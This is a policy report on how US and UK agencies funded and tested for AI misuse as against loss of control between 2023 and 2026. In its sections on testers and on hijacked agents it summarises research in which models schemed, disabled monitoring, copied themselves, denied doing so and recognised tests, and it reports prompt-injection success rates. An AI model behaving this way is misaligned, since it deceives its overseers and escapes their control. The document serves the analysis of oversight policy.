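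The national laboratories also worked directly with AI companies. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether a model that could see and listen would help people with laboratory work. The institute later recommended a similar experiment. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been testing Anthropic's models since that spring to see whether they would disclose dangerous nuclear information, and in 2025 it helped the company build a filter to detect conversations involving such information. AI companies cannot easily run these tests themselves, because most of their employees do not know the secrets and could not lawfully be told them just to check a chatbot.

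Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are. The published American biology test consisted of ordinary research questions, and the British withheld their biology results altogether. The public record therefore probably leaves out some of the biological testing that was done. There may also be unpublished work on autonomy, but there is less reason to keep it secret.

### Guidance for preventing misuse

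US AISI's main written advice to companies was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on January 15, 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft sets seven voluntary objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse before they train a model to monitoring it after release and publishing what they did.

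The guidance centers on a "threat profile" that a developer writes before training. The profile lists who might abuse the model, the steps they would need to take, which of those steps the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The developer then estimates the model's "marginal risk", which is the danger it adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. This keeps a company from treating every chemistry answer as a weapons recipe. Both the profile and the estimate assume that the threat is a person with bad intentions.

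The draft defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately use a model to cause harm, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. It also reproduces the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the phrase about evading human control. The guidelines therefore cover a model that qualifies because it can evade control, but only for the risk that someone will misuse it. The institute recommends that developers also manage other risks, and refers them to NIST's general AI framework and its supplement on generative AI.

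The second draft added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they were meant to help companies apply the guidelines in "high-priority" areas. The guidance has no appendix on autonomy, which was not among the topics the memorandum had suggested.

Much of the advice would still help a company worried about losing control of its models. The institute suggests testing models during training as well as before release, restricting and logging employees' access to the most dangerous models, preventing theft of model weights, and delaying development if safeguards are inadequate. Each measure would need some adaptation. The section on unauthorized access, for example, discusses outside attackers and malicious insiders. A company could apply many of the same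 barriers to a model that tried to copy its own weights, but the section does not suggest this.

The draft also mentions tests in which an AI system completes a task entirely by itself. According to the draft, most misuse still involves a malicious person giving the instructions, and only parts of the job may be fully automatic. It therefore treats autonomy as a feature of the attacker's tool.

### Who tested for deception and autonomy

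In early 2023, before the institute existed, OpenAI let a team from Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, examine GPT-4 ahead of its release. The team, which later became a separate organization called METR, tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the versions it tried could not do this effectively.

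In 2024, Apollo Research studied deception by giving several leading models a goal, then letting them discover that their overseers planned to do something that would prevent it. Some models schemed, for instance by trying to disable a monitoring system or copy themselves elsewhere. When Apollo questioned o1 afterward, the model usually denied what it had done. The situations were artificial, and in some the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The tests showed that models could behave this way, but provided little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

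In October 2024 Anthropic published a set of sabotage tests it had run on its own models. The tests checked whether a model could mislead a person into a bad decision, slip errors into computer code, hide its abilities from testers, or undermine a system for monitoring other AI models. The company judged that light precautions against sabotage were still enough for its models at the time.

Companies usually published the results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the company's research on monitoring the model's written reasoning for deception. According to OpenAI, outside testers worked on subjects including the model's ability to do AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI also reported that the American and British institutes had tested the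 model, but the card does not include their findings, which the institutes published about two weeks later.

The table compares that report with the 2025 reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. It lists the main testers for each risk and the subjects the US government examined before release.

| System card | Deception or sabotage | Autonomous action | Biological misuse | Subjects of US government tests |
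|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI, METR | OpenAI with outside specialists | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, Apollo Research | Anthropic | Anthropic with outside specialists | CBRN, cyber, autonomous capabilities |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI, METR | OpenAI with outside specialists | Biology and chemistry, cyber, safeguards |

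In all three reports the government tested biology, and no company lists deception among the government's subjects. Three reports are a small sample, and other models might change the details. The Opus 4 entry is an important exception on autonomy because it shows that the institute could take up the subject when it chose to. Anthropic gives only the name of the area, so it is unclear whether the tests went beyond programming tasks like those of 2024.

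Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed readily, and Anthropic changed the model before launch. But Apollo and METR are private organizations that depend on companies for access and have no authority over a company that ignores them. No one in the US government had the job of acting on their findings, whereas Homeland Security or HHS might act on a report that a model could help make a pathogen.

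In spring 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published results from tests of several public models, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The tests covered four subjects: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and "Autonomous Systems". The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then. By September 2025 it was also testing a new Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions. Like the US, Britain already had agencies for biological weapons, so having such agencies does not by itself prevent a government from working on autonomy. Britain gave that work to a new office early and let it hire researchers for it.

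### Hijacked agents and Chinese models

In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. The institute tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public set of simulated workplaces. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. After specialists designed new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

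This was the institute's closest published work to loss of control, because the agent acts against its user's wishes, but this report classes it as misuse because the attacker has control. The finding that standard tests greatly underestimate a determined opponent may apply to both misuse and loss of control, since a model trying to get around its restrictions would also not be limited to the methods its testers had thought of.

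In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission. That September, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found DeepSeek's models weaker, especially at software and cyber tasks, and less secure. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American agents to follow a hijacker's instructions. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives.

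The DeepSeek evaluation shows that the center could still do substantial technical work after its change of mission, and that the focus of its testing had moved toward competition with China. NIST's page for the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should concentrate on. Staff must also look for "covert, malicious behavior", which fairly describes much of what Apollo tests for. But that task concerns systems made by adversaries, where the worry is that a foreign government planted the behavior. An American model that learned during training to deceive its developers would not obviously fall under it. The center has since continued both kinds of work, assessing another Chinese model in 2026 and researching AI agents that cheat in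 evaluations.

### Was there a usable test?

A defender of the institute could argue that none of this reflects neglect. Nobody had a reliable test for loss of control, so no agency could have run one. As late as 2025, Somani and colleagues found no agreement on the warning signs, and MIRI, which wanted such tests, acknowledged that they were difficult.

The objection is weakest for tests of ability. METR had tasks for testing autonomous action, with measurements of how long human experts needed to complete them, and the British institute used these tasks in its joint exercise with the American institute. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication before the American institute opened, and the center's founder was now the institute's head of AI safety. The American institute could have run such tests, and by 2025 it apparently had run some.

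Tests of whether a model would turn against its operators have no human baseline, and a model may behave well because it has recognized a test. Apollo did not publish its work on scheming models until December 2024, too late for the Claude tests and almost too late for o1. Even with that work, a tester would have had to judge how much a model's behavior in an invented scenario revealed about its behavior in real use. Models recognizing tests remained a problem when the British institute and Apollo examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often appeared to know that it was being tested.

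Biology did not have a validated test either. The American institute used multiple-choice questions about harmless research and published the scores as a first step, while stating that it was uncertain what they meant for real danger. If it had required proof that a test predicted real harm, it would have had little to publish on any subject. By the standard it applied to biology, a rough test for deception would also have been worth running.

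The institute also had less than eight weeks between its agreements with the companies and the release of the upgraded Claude. Every test the American side used in the two joint reports, whether for biology, hacking, software or safeguards, was a public one that someone else had built. With so little time, the institute had reason to use existing tests, and in autumn 2024 more of these were available for biology and hacking than for deception. The shortage of ready-made deception tests therefore explains part of the gap in 2024, but less of the gap in 2025, when Apollo was testing new models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, METR was testing one for OpenAI, and the center was evaluating DeepSeek.

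## 2023 to 2025: the money for each risk

The US AI Safety Institute tested Claude and o1 in 2024 on a budget of at most $10 million a year. The Homeland Security office that wrote the report on AI and CBRN weapons had about $409 million. Comparing the two budgets is a poor guide to spending on AI risks, because the Homeland Security office spent much of its money on things like radiation detectors and air samplers. A fair comparison would count only AI spending, which federal budgets rarely list separately.

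Federal fiscal years start on October 1 and are numbered by the calendar year in which they end, so fiscal 2024 began a month before Vice President Harris announced the institute. Besides appropriating money, Congress can pass an authorization, which sets an amount it may appropriate later but provides no money itself.

### Biodefense budgets

President Biden requested $420.0 million for the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office for fiscal 2025, and Congress provided $409.4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025). Congress provided the money through a full-year continuing resolution, which mostly repeats the previous year's amounts, so the office probably had a similar sum in fiscal 2024. It had 286 funded positions that year.

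For fiscal 2026, President Trump requested nothing for the office and proposed spreading its work across the department. Congress broke up the office but kept most of its funding. The transfers listed in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) add up to about $374 million, 9 percent less than the office received the year before.

| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
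| Biological Support Program | $84 million |
| Detection systems, mainly for radiation, and the Securing the Cities program | $80 million |
| Mission and operational support | $79 million |
| Risk analysis, detection planning and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57 million |
| Research, forensics and new detection technology | $54 million |
| Training and exercises | $20 million |

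Only the money in the first row is entirely for biology, and it makes up less than a quarter of the total. Some of the research and analysis money also goes to biology, but the published amounts don't show how much. None of the items mentions AI.

The Defense Department's program is larger. The table gives three of its research lines in millions of dollars. The figures come from *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* and related entries by HigherGov, a company that tracks government contracts and budgets.

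| Research line | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and validation | 246.5 | 283.3 | 290.1 | 272.9 |
| Advanced development | 221.2 | 247.4 | 232.6 | 247.0 |
| Basic research | 39.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| Total of the three | 506.7 | 564.2 | 560.4 | 556.6 |

For fiscal 2026, the department also requested $208.1 million for detection equipment, $79.1 million for systems already in service and $67.3 million for management, according to HigherGov. The six lines total about $911 million, which is a minimum because the program has other lines. AI appears in the basic research line as a tool for discovering new materials, and HigherGov reports that funding for this was due to fall in 2026.

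The largest sums went to HHS. Congress gave BARDA, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs, $950 million for fiscal 2023 and $1.015 billion for fiscal 2024. Project BioShield, the fund that HHS uses to buy such products, received $820 million and then $825 million. The Strategic National Stockpile received $965 million and then $980 million. Total funding for the three rose from about $2.74 billion to $2.82 billion.

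This money could be counted as spending on AI risk, because the stockpile protects people from biological misuse of AI. An anthrax drug would work just as well if the attacker had used a chatbot. But Congress was buying these drugs long before chatbots could give useful advice, and it would have kept buying them without AI.

The Energy Department's share is the hardest to isolate. Biden's fiscal 2025 budget proposed $455 million for the department to strengthen AI, cybersecurity and the resilience of the energy sector, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration’s FY2025 Budget Proposal*. That sum covers far more than testing AI models for dangerous knowledge. Other departments also paid for some of the national laboratories' biological work, and part of the model testing was classified.

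### The institute's request

Congress funded the institute's first year by letting NIST take money from its other research. It cut NIST's research program from $890 million to $857 million for fiscal 2024 and let NIST spend up to $10 million of that on the institute, according to a June 2024 budget presentation (NIST 2024). The rest of the program could therefore lose as much as $43 million. Meanwhile, the money that passes through NIST's research account to community projects rose from $62.5 million to more than $222 million.

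In March 2024, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards. That was more than three quarters of the new program money NIST wanted for research. The same budget would have cut the agency's total funding by $129 million.

The request covered more than the AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute says the money was to invest in the AI Safety Institute and to expand on Executive Order 14110. WTTL, a trade newsletter, reported that the AI Safety Institute would get $50 million of $76 million in new AI spending at the Commerce Department. Either way, its budget would have grown several times over.

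In April 2024 more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups signed a letter urging Congress to fund the request in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), but Congress did not. The continuing resolution of March 2025 extended the 2024 arrangement, including the $10 million limit, through September 2025.

In May 2025 a smaller coalition asked for the same $47.7 million, since NIST had not yet submitted a new budget, in a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) published. The signers included Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, all of which take loss of control seriously. Yet they argued that the money would help prevent misuse of AI by people who want to undermine public safety and national security, and did not mention AI systems escaping control. They may have chosen the argument they thought appropriators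 would accept, which would suggest that work on misuse was easier to fund than work on loss of control.

For fiscal 2026, Congress rejected a proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million and gave the agency $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Federal Budget IQ reported that this was $392 million more than the year before. In the statement explaining the law, appropriators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million on the center, by then called CAISI. In a 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

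| Fiscal year | Request | What Congress allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because the institute did not exist when the president sent the budget | Up to $10 million from NIST's research money |
| 2025 | $47.7 million and 44 positions, shared with NIST's other AI work | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | The president's outline of May 2025 does not mention NIST's AI work | Up to $10 million |

By mid-2026 Congress was considering a larger sum. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte said that was too little for all the work the bill would assign to the center. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the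 right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

### Why an existing budget helps

An agency with its own budget can often take on a new task without asking Congress. When Executive Order 14110 told Homeland Security to report on AI and CBRN weapons, the weapons office could assign people it already employed, so its director did not need a vote in Congress. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, ten employees working only on the report for six months would have taken up less than 2 percent of the office's positions for the year.

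The institute had no such staff to reassign. To hire a biologist or an expert on deceptive models, NIST had to take money from other research or wait for an appropriation. The continuing resolution widened the gap, because such laws keep existing programs going and usually don't fund new proposals. In fiscal 2025 it provided $409.4 million for the weapons office and kept the institute at its original $10 million limit.

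An agency that can absorb a task into its normal work has an advantage, but its spending on the task is harder to trace because the task does not need a separate budget line. The public can see that Homeland Security produced a report but not what the report cost. The institute's budget is visible because the institute was new.

The need for a new appropriation cannot be the whole explanation, though. Congress funds new things when enough members want them, and in fiscal 2026 it gave NIST $392 million more while leaving the center's limit unchanged. Ting's question about whether legislators wanted the work done applies here. By the third year, the $10 million looks more like a choice than an accident of timing.

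### Grants for AI safety research

The federal program most obviously connected to AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with the private funder Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in grants through the program for basic research on systems that learn from data and on how to establish their safety with high confidence. Some of this research might help people keep control of an advanced AI system, but the program covered safety much more broadly.

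DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, supported related work. Its AI Quantified program, for example, funds research into mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. That research could help against loss of control, but DARPA is mainly interested in whether military systems work reliably, so counting its entire AI assurance budget as spending on loss of control would overstate that spending.

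### Two comparisons

In a raw comparison for fiscal 2025, the main biodefense budgets total about $3.8 billion, or 380 times the $10 million limit for the AI institute. Homeland Security's weapons office had $409 million, the three Defense research lines had $560 million, and the three HHS funds had about $2.82 billion if they stayed at their 2024 levels.

That ratio is misleading because it compares general protection against one hazard with specific work on another. The general protection against loss of control is cybersecurity. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, had about $2.87 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the ratio counts vaccines, it should also count cybersecurity, which shrinks it to about 1.3 to one. The smaller ratio is also misleading, because most of CISA's work concerns ordinary criminals and foreign spies.

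A more useful comparison covers only money aimed at the AI risk itself, which requires assumptions. On the biological side, it is unclear how much of the $3.8 billion paid for work on AI misuse. The known results were modest: a 24-page report, a National Academies study, some work on DNA screening, and advice to other agencies. A share of 0.1 percent ($3.8 million) seems plausible, and 1 percent ($38 million) seems generous.

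The estimate also divides the institute's own $10 million budget equally among the four subjects that the institute tested in 2024. The low estimate excludes the software and AI development tests because they measured only general ability. The high estimate includes them, along with all of the NSF grants, spread over three years.

| Yearly spending | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefense agencies' work on AI | $3.8 million | $38 million |
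| Institute's biology tests | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| **AI-related biological risk** | **about $6 million** | **about $40 million** |
| Institute's software and AI development tests | $0 | $2.5 million |
| NSF safety grants | $0 | $3.6 million |
| **Loss of control** | **$0** | **about $6 million** |

The two risks received about the same amount under the low estimate for biology and the high one for loss of control. Biology received 16 times as much under its high estimate if only the institute's software tests count as loss-of-control spending. If those tests don't count either, there was no identifiable federal money for loss of control. Biology probably received several times as much, because the amounts are equal only under two assumptions that both favor loss of control. But the gap is far smaller than 380 to one.

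Several figures could move the result:

- The Energy Department's classified testing would raise the biological total, though much of that work was nuclear.
- Defense and Homeland Security combine chemical and biological work in many of their budget lines, so the $3.8 billion includes money for gas masks.
- The institute may not have divided its effort evenly. If it had spent its whole budget on loss of control, the high estimate would still be only about $14 million.

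The high estimates of funding for the two risks differ by only $34 million, less than the increase NIST requested in March 2024. One appropriation of that size for the institute could have closed the gap if the institute had spent the money on loss of control.

### The British institute

Britain gave its institute far more money. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of DSIT (2025), which planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate implied by The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American center's $10 million was about one eighth of the British budget. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, so the gap is much wider relative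 to national income.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. The New York Times counted about 100 employees at the British institute in May 2026. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold from that August, put the American center at roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. The British institute therefore has about $800,000 per employee and the American center perhaps $330,000, using the $10 million figure. Part of the British money goes to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grant funding, about twice the American center's yearly limit, though it may pay this out over several years.

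Despite its funding, the British institute can pay staff below its senior leaders no more than £145,000 a year, and many employees gave up offers worth millions at AI companies. It also has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models.

The British budget is not all for loss of control either. The New York Times lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior as the institute's main concerns. Another group at the institute studies whether models recognize tests and change their behavior, which is closer to loss of control. If the institute spent only a fifth of its £60 million on work like this, that would still be about $16 million a year, more than the American center has for everything. The fifth is a guess, since the published budget has no breakdown by subject.

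In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package gave £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, so biology received the larger sum in Britain too. Of that, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Like the Pentagon's search for new materials, this spending uses AI as a tool, in this case to improve biodefense. The AI Security Institute remained responsible for testing AI models for danger.

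## 2025: a narrower mandate for AI testing, and cuts to biodefense offices

In 2025 the Trump administration dropped system autonomy, the official label closest to loss of control, from the list of risks that the government's AI testers should focus on. Biology stayed on the list, but the administration cut or emptied several offices that protect the country against biological attack. Two senators proposed making the Energy Department responsible for evaluating loss of control, while Congress took the smaller step of creating a Pentagon committee on advanced AI.

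### A new name and a shorter list

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in his first week in office. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the quick reversal as an example of how brittle AI rules become when they depend on a cooperative president. The revocation did less damage to the work on biology, because Homeland Security had already delivered its report on AI and CBRN weapons and the National Academies were close to finishing their study. The departments behind this work also kept their own laws and budgets. Loss of control had appeared in the order mainly in a definition and in a line about companies' tests for self-replication, and both lapsed.

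Virtually all of the AI Safety Institute's staff were probationary employees, and an early personnel memo seemed to tell agencies to dismiss such employees, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The administration then amended the memo to make clear that it was not ordering dismissals. The newsletter argued for keeping the institute on the grounds that the government should know whether frontier models could cause catastrophe "in the hands of determined malicious actors".

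On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. The tests should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's October 2024 list had the same three items and a fourth, system autonomy. Because of the words "such as", the center could still test for autonomy, but it was no longer instructed to.

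Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". Limiting testing to demonstrable risks could be sensible for a small office, which can't investigate every hypothetical danger. But if a risk is demonstrable when testers can produce some early evidence of it, then deception by AI models qualified about as well as biological risks did, given Apollo Research's 2024 experiments on scheming models.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Both were partly right, since the center kept its agreements and testing role but changed its priorities.

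The companies' safety reports list autonomous capabilities among what the government tested in Claude Opus 4, before the renaming, but not in GPT-5, after it. This is only a weak hint of a change, and two reports from different companies can't show that the new mission was the reason. The shorter list still appeared in January 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) used the same three examples to describe the center's security tests.

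### Two kinds of work in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 100 directives to federal agencies. Officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The plan covers biological misuse and AI control in separate chapters and calls for different kinds of work on each, according to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

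The chapter on diplomacy and security, which covers biology, puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It calls on agencies to keep these evaluations up to date and hire leading AI researchers. A separate section on biosecurity requires institutions with federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and calls for enforcement in place of the voluntary attestations that the Biden administration had accepted.

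The White House discussed control in the AI Action Plan's chapter on accelerating innovation. It conceded that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so the model's behavior is hard to predict. It presented this as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Its remedy is a technology program on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to adversarial inputs, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Several departments are also to organize a hackathon at which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

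Among AI safety researchers, "control" usually means precautions that should work even if a model is trying to get around them, such as having a second model check everything the first one does. The plan does not define the term, so DARPA could adopt the researchers' meaning or treat control as ordinary reliability engineering for military equipment.

| | October 2024 memorandum | June 2025 mission | July 2025 Action Plan |
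|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Commerce tests models; Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce plan classified tests | A named example of a risk to concentrate on | Security evaluations led by CAISI; DNA screening with enforcement |
| Cyberattack | Commerce and the NSA test models | A named example | Security evaluations led by CAISI; threat sharing led by Homeland Security |
| Loss of control (nearest label) | "System autonomy": Commerce tests models | No equivalent for American models | "AI control": DARPA research program and a hackathon |

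The difference between an evaluation and a research program matters for who owns a risk. Testers have to repeat an evaluation for every important new model, and somebody has to receive a bad result. If CAISI found that a model gave expert help with growing a pathogen, it could call the people at Homeland Security or HHS who are responsible for that risk. A DARPA-funded team that found a model deceiving its operators would probably write a paper. Its work could help establish accepted test methods, one of the six conditions for owning a risk, and would bring some money and staff. It would not create a duty to respond, an emergency plan, or a committee that holds an agency accountable for having one.

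There is a good argument for doing the research first, because nobody had reliable tests of whether a model would turn against its operators. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that each of the three research measures seemed useful for frontier AI security. But tests for biological risk were also immature, and the White House ordered evaluations of that risk without waiting for better tests. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins then published a guide to carrying them out, advising CAISI to start with pandemic-scale risks.

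The plan's section on incident response comes closer to what a loss-of-control emergency would need. NIST is to work with industry so that response teams have standards and equipment for AI, including portable "fly-away kits". CISA is to revise its playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult CAISI and their own AI officers. These measures could help a hospital locked out of its computers. But their stated purpose is to limit the damage "if systems fail", and an AI system that works well and resists being shut off would be harder to deal with than one that has failed.

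### Biodefense offices lose people

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons, had been without legal authorization since December 2023. According to Federal News Network, it lost 24 employees, about a tenth of its staff, between October 2023 and February 2024. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, blamed the losses on the uncertainty. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* attributes the delay in renewing the authorization to procedural maneuvers by Senator Rand Paul, and puts the office at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

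In February 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, began to target the office's biological detection program, according to *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The chronology also estimates that DOGE fired 130 people at CISA the same month. CISA would be the agency most likely to help if an AI system disabled hospitals and ports.

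Callahan, who had left by then, argued against closing the weapons office in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Her example was a swarm of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium. Congress nevertheless broke up the office in the fiscal 2026 spending law. According to Coyle's *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), its radiation scanners went to the border agency, its training went to FEMA, and a civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary. Coyle, who writes about chemical security, thought some of these moves made sense but expected the coordinator to have much less influence. Most of the funding remained, so the main loss was a senior official who could argue for this work inside the department.

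Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022 to coordinate federal departments, but never appropriated money for it. Other agencies lent it staff and kept paying their salaries, according to KVIA. The office had 15 employees at its 2024 peak by one count and more than 20 by another. The Trump administration inherited six, and all had left by the end of June 2025, a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health. Gerald Parker held a biosecurity post at the National Security Council, though several outlets had described him as the office's new director. After he resigned in July, both the office and the council's biosecurity unit were empty.

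In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed one official to run the pandemic office, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were jointly handling preparedness. One former official blamed White House staff turnover for missed deadlines under Trump's 2025 order on biological research. About a year after the order, the new guidelines for researchers were still unfinished.

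At HHS, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced in March 2025 that he would move the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which holds the national stockpile of medicines and BARDA, into the CDC. By law, the office's head must report directly to the secretary, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Announces “Dramatic Restructuring”*. In NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, a former official said the country would "get left in the dust" in preparing for disasters. Lawsuits delayed the reorganization, but most of the layoffs went ahead. The department lost more than 15,000 people between the end of the Biden administration and fall 2025, according to Healthcare Dive (2026). Only a small share of them can have worked on biological weapons, so the total overstates the damage to biodefense.

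An office responsible for a risk may still lack the capacity to deal with it. The pandemic office had a legal duty, a seat on the National Security Council and a playbook for outbreaks, yet it emptied in six months because it depended on borrowed staff. Wasil and colleagues had proposed that office in 2024 as the model for an office for AI emergencies. An AI office with a statute but no appropriation could disappear as easily.

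The laws still made some difference. Critics of the cuts could cite a statute requiring the pandemic office to exist, and the White House had a vacant post to fill when it wanted someone in charge again. No such post existed for loss of control, so critics could not fault the administration for leaving it vacant.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29. The 2024 Senate bill would have barred its proposed office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. The 2025 bill lists a "loss-of-control scenario" first among the incidents it covers. It does not name biological weapons, although "weaponization" by adversaries or terrorists would include them.

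The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, commission outside assessments where feasible, and recommend ways to contain a dangerous system. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. It would also have to develop options for the arrival of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

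Anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run must participate. This fixes a weakness of the 2024 bill, which called for reviews only before release.

The definition of loss of control is much harder to defend. It lists seven alternative criteria, and meeting any one is enough. Some describe alarming behavior, such as subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Others cover any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would include a chatbot that writes 120 words when told to write 100. The program's main job is to collect data on how likely such incidents are, but under this wording the likelihood is close to 100 percent for every current model, so the data would not be useful to Congress. Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control would help separate trivial cases from emergencies, but the bill does not require the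 department to grade incidents by severity.

The bill would give the department a legal duty, regular reports to Congress, and the beginnings of test methods and a response plan. It authorizes no money and leaves the secretary to suggest later what funds or new offices a permanent system might need. Hawley's office emphasized national security, civil liberties and labor protections more than runaway AI in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill after it was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

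### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress did pass a narrower measure in section 1535 of the annual defense act, which became law in December 2025 and provided for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A July 2025 bill, *119 S2604 IS*, would have created a similar body at the Pentagon, the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the Futures committee's job as examining the military implications of very advanced AI.

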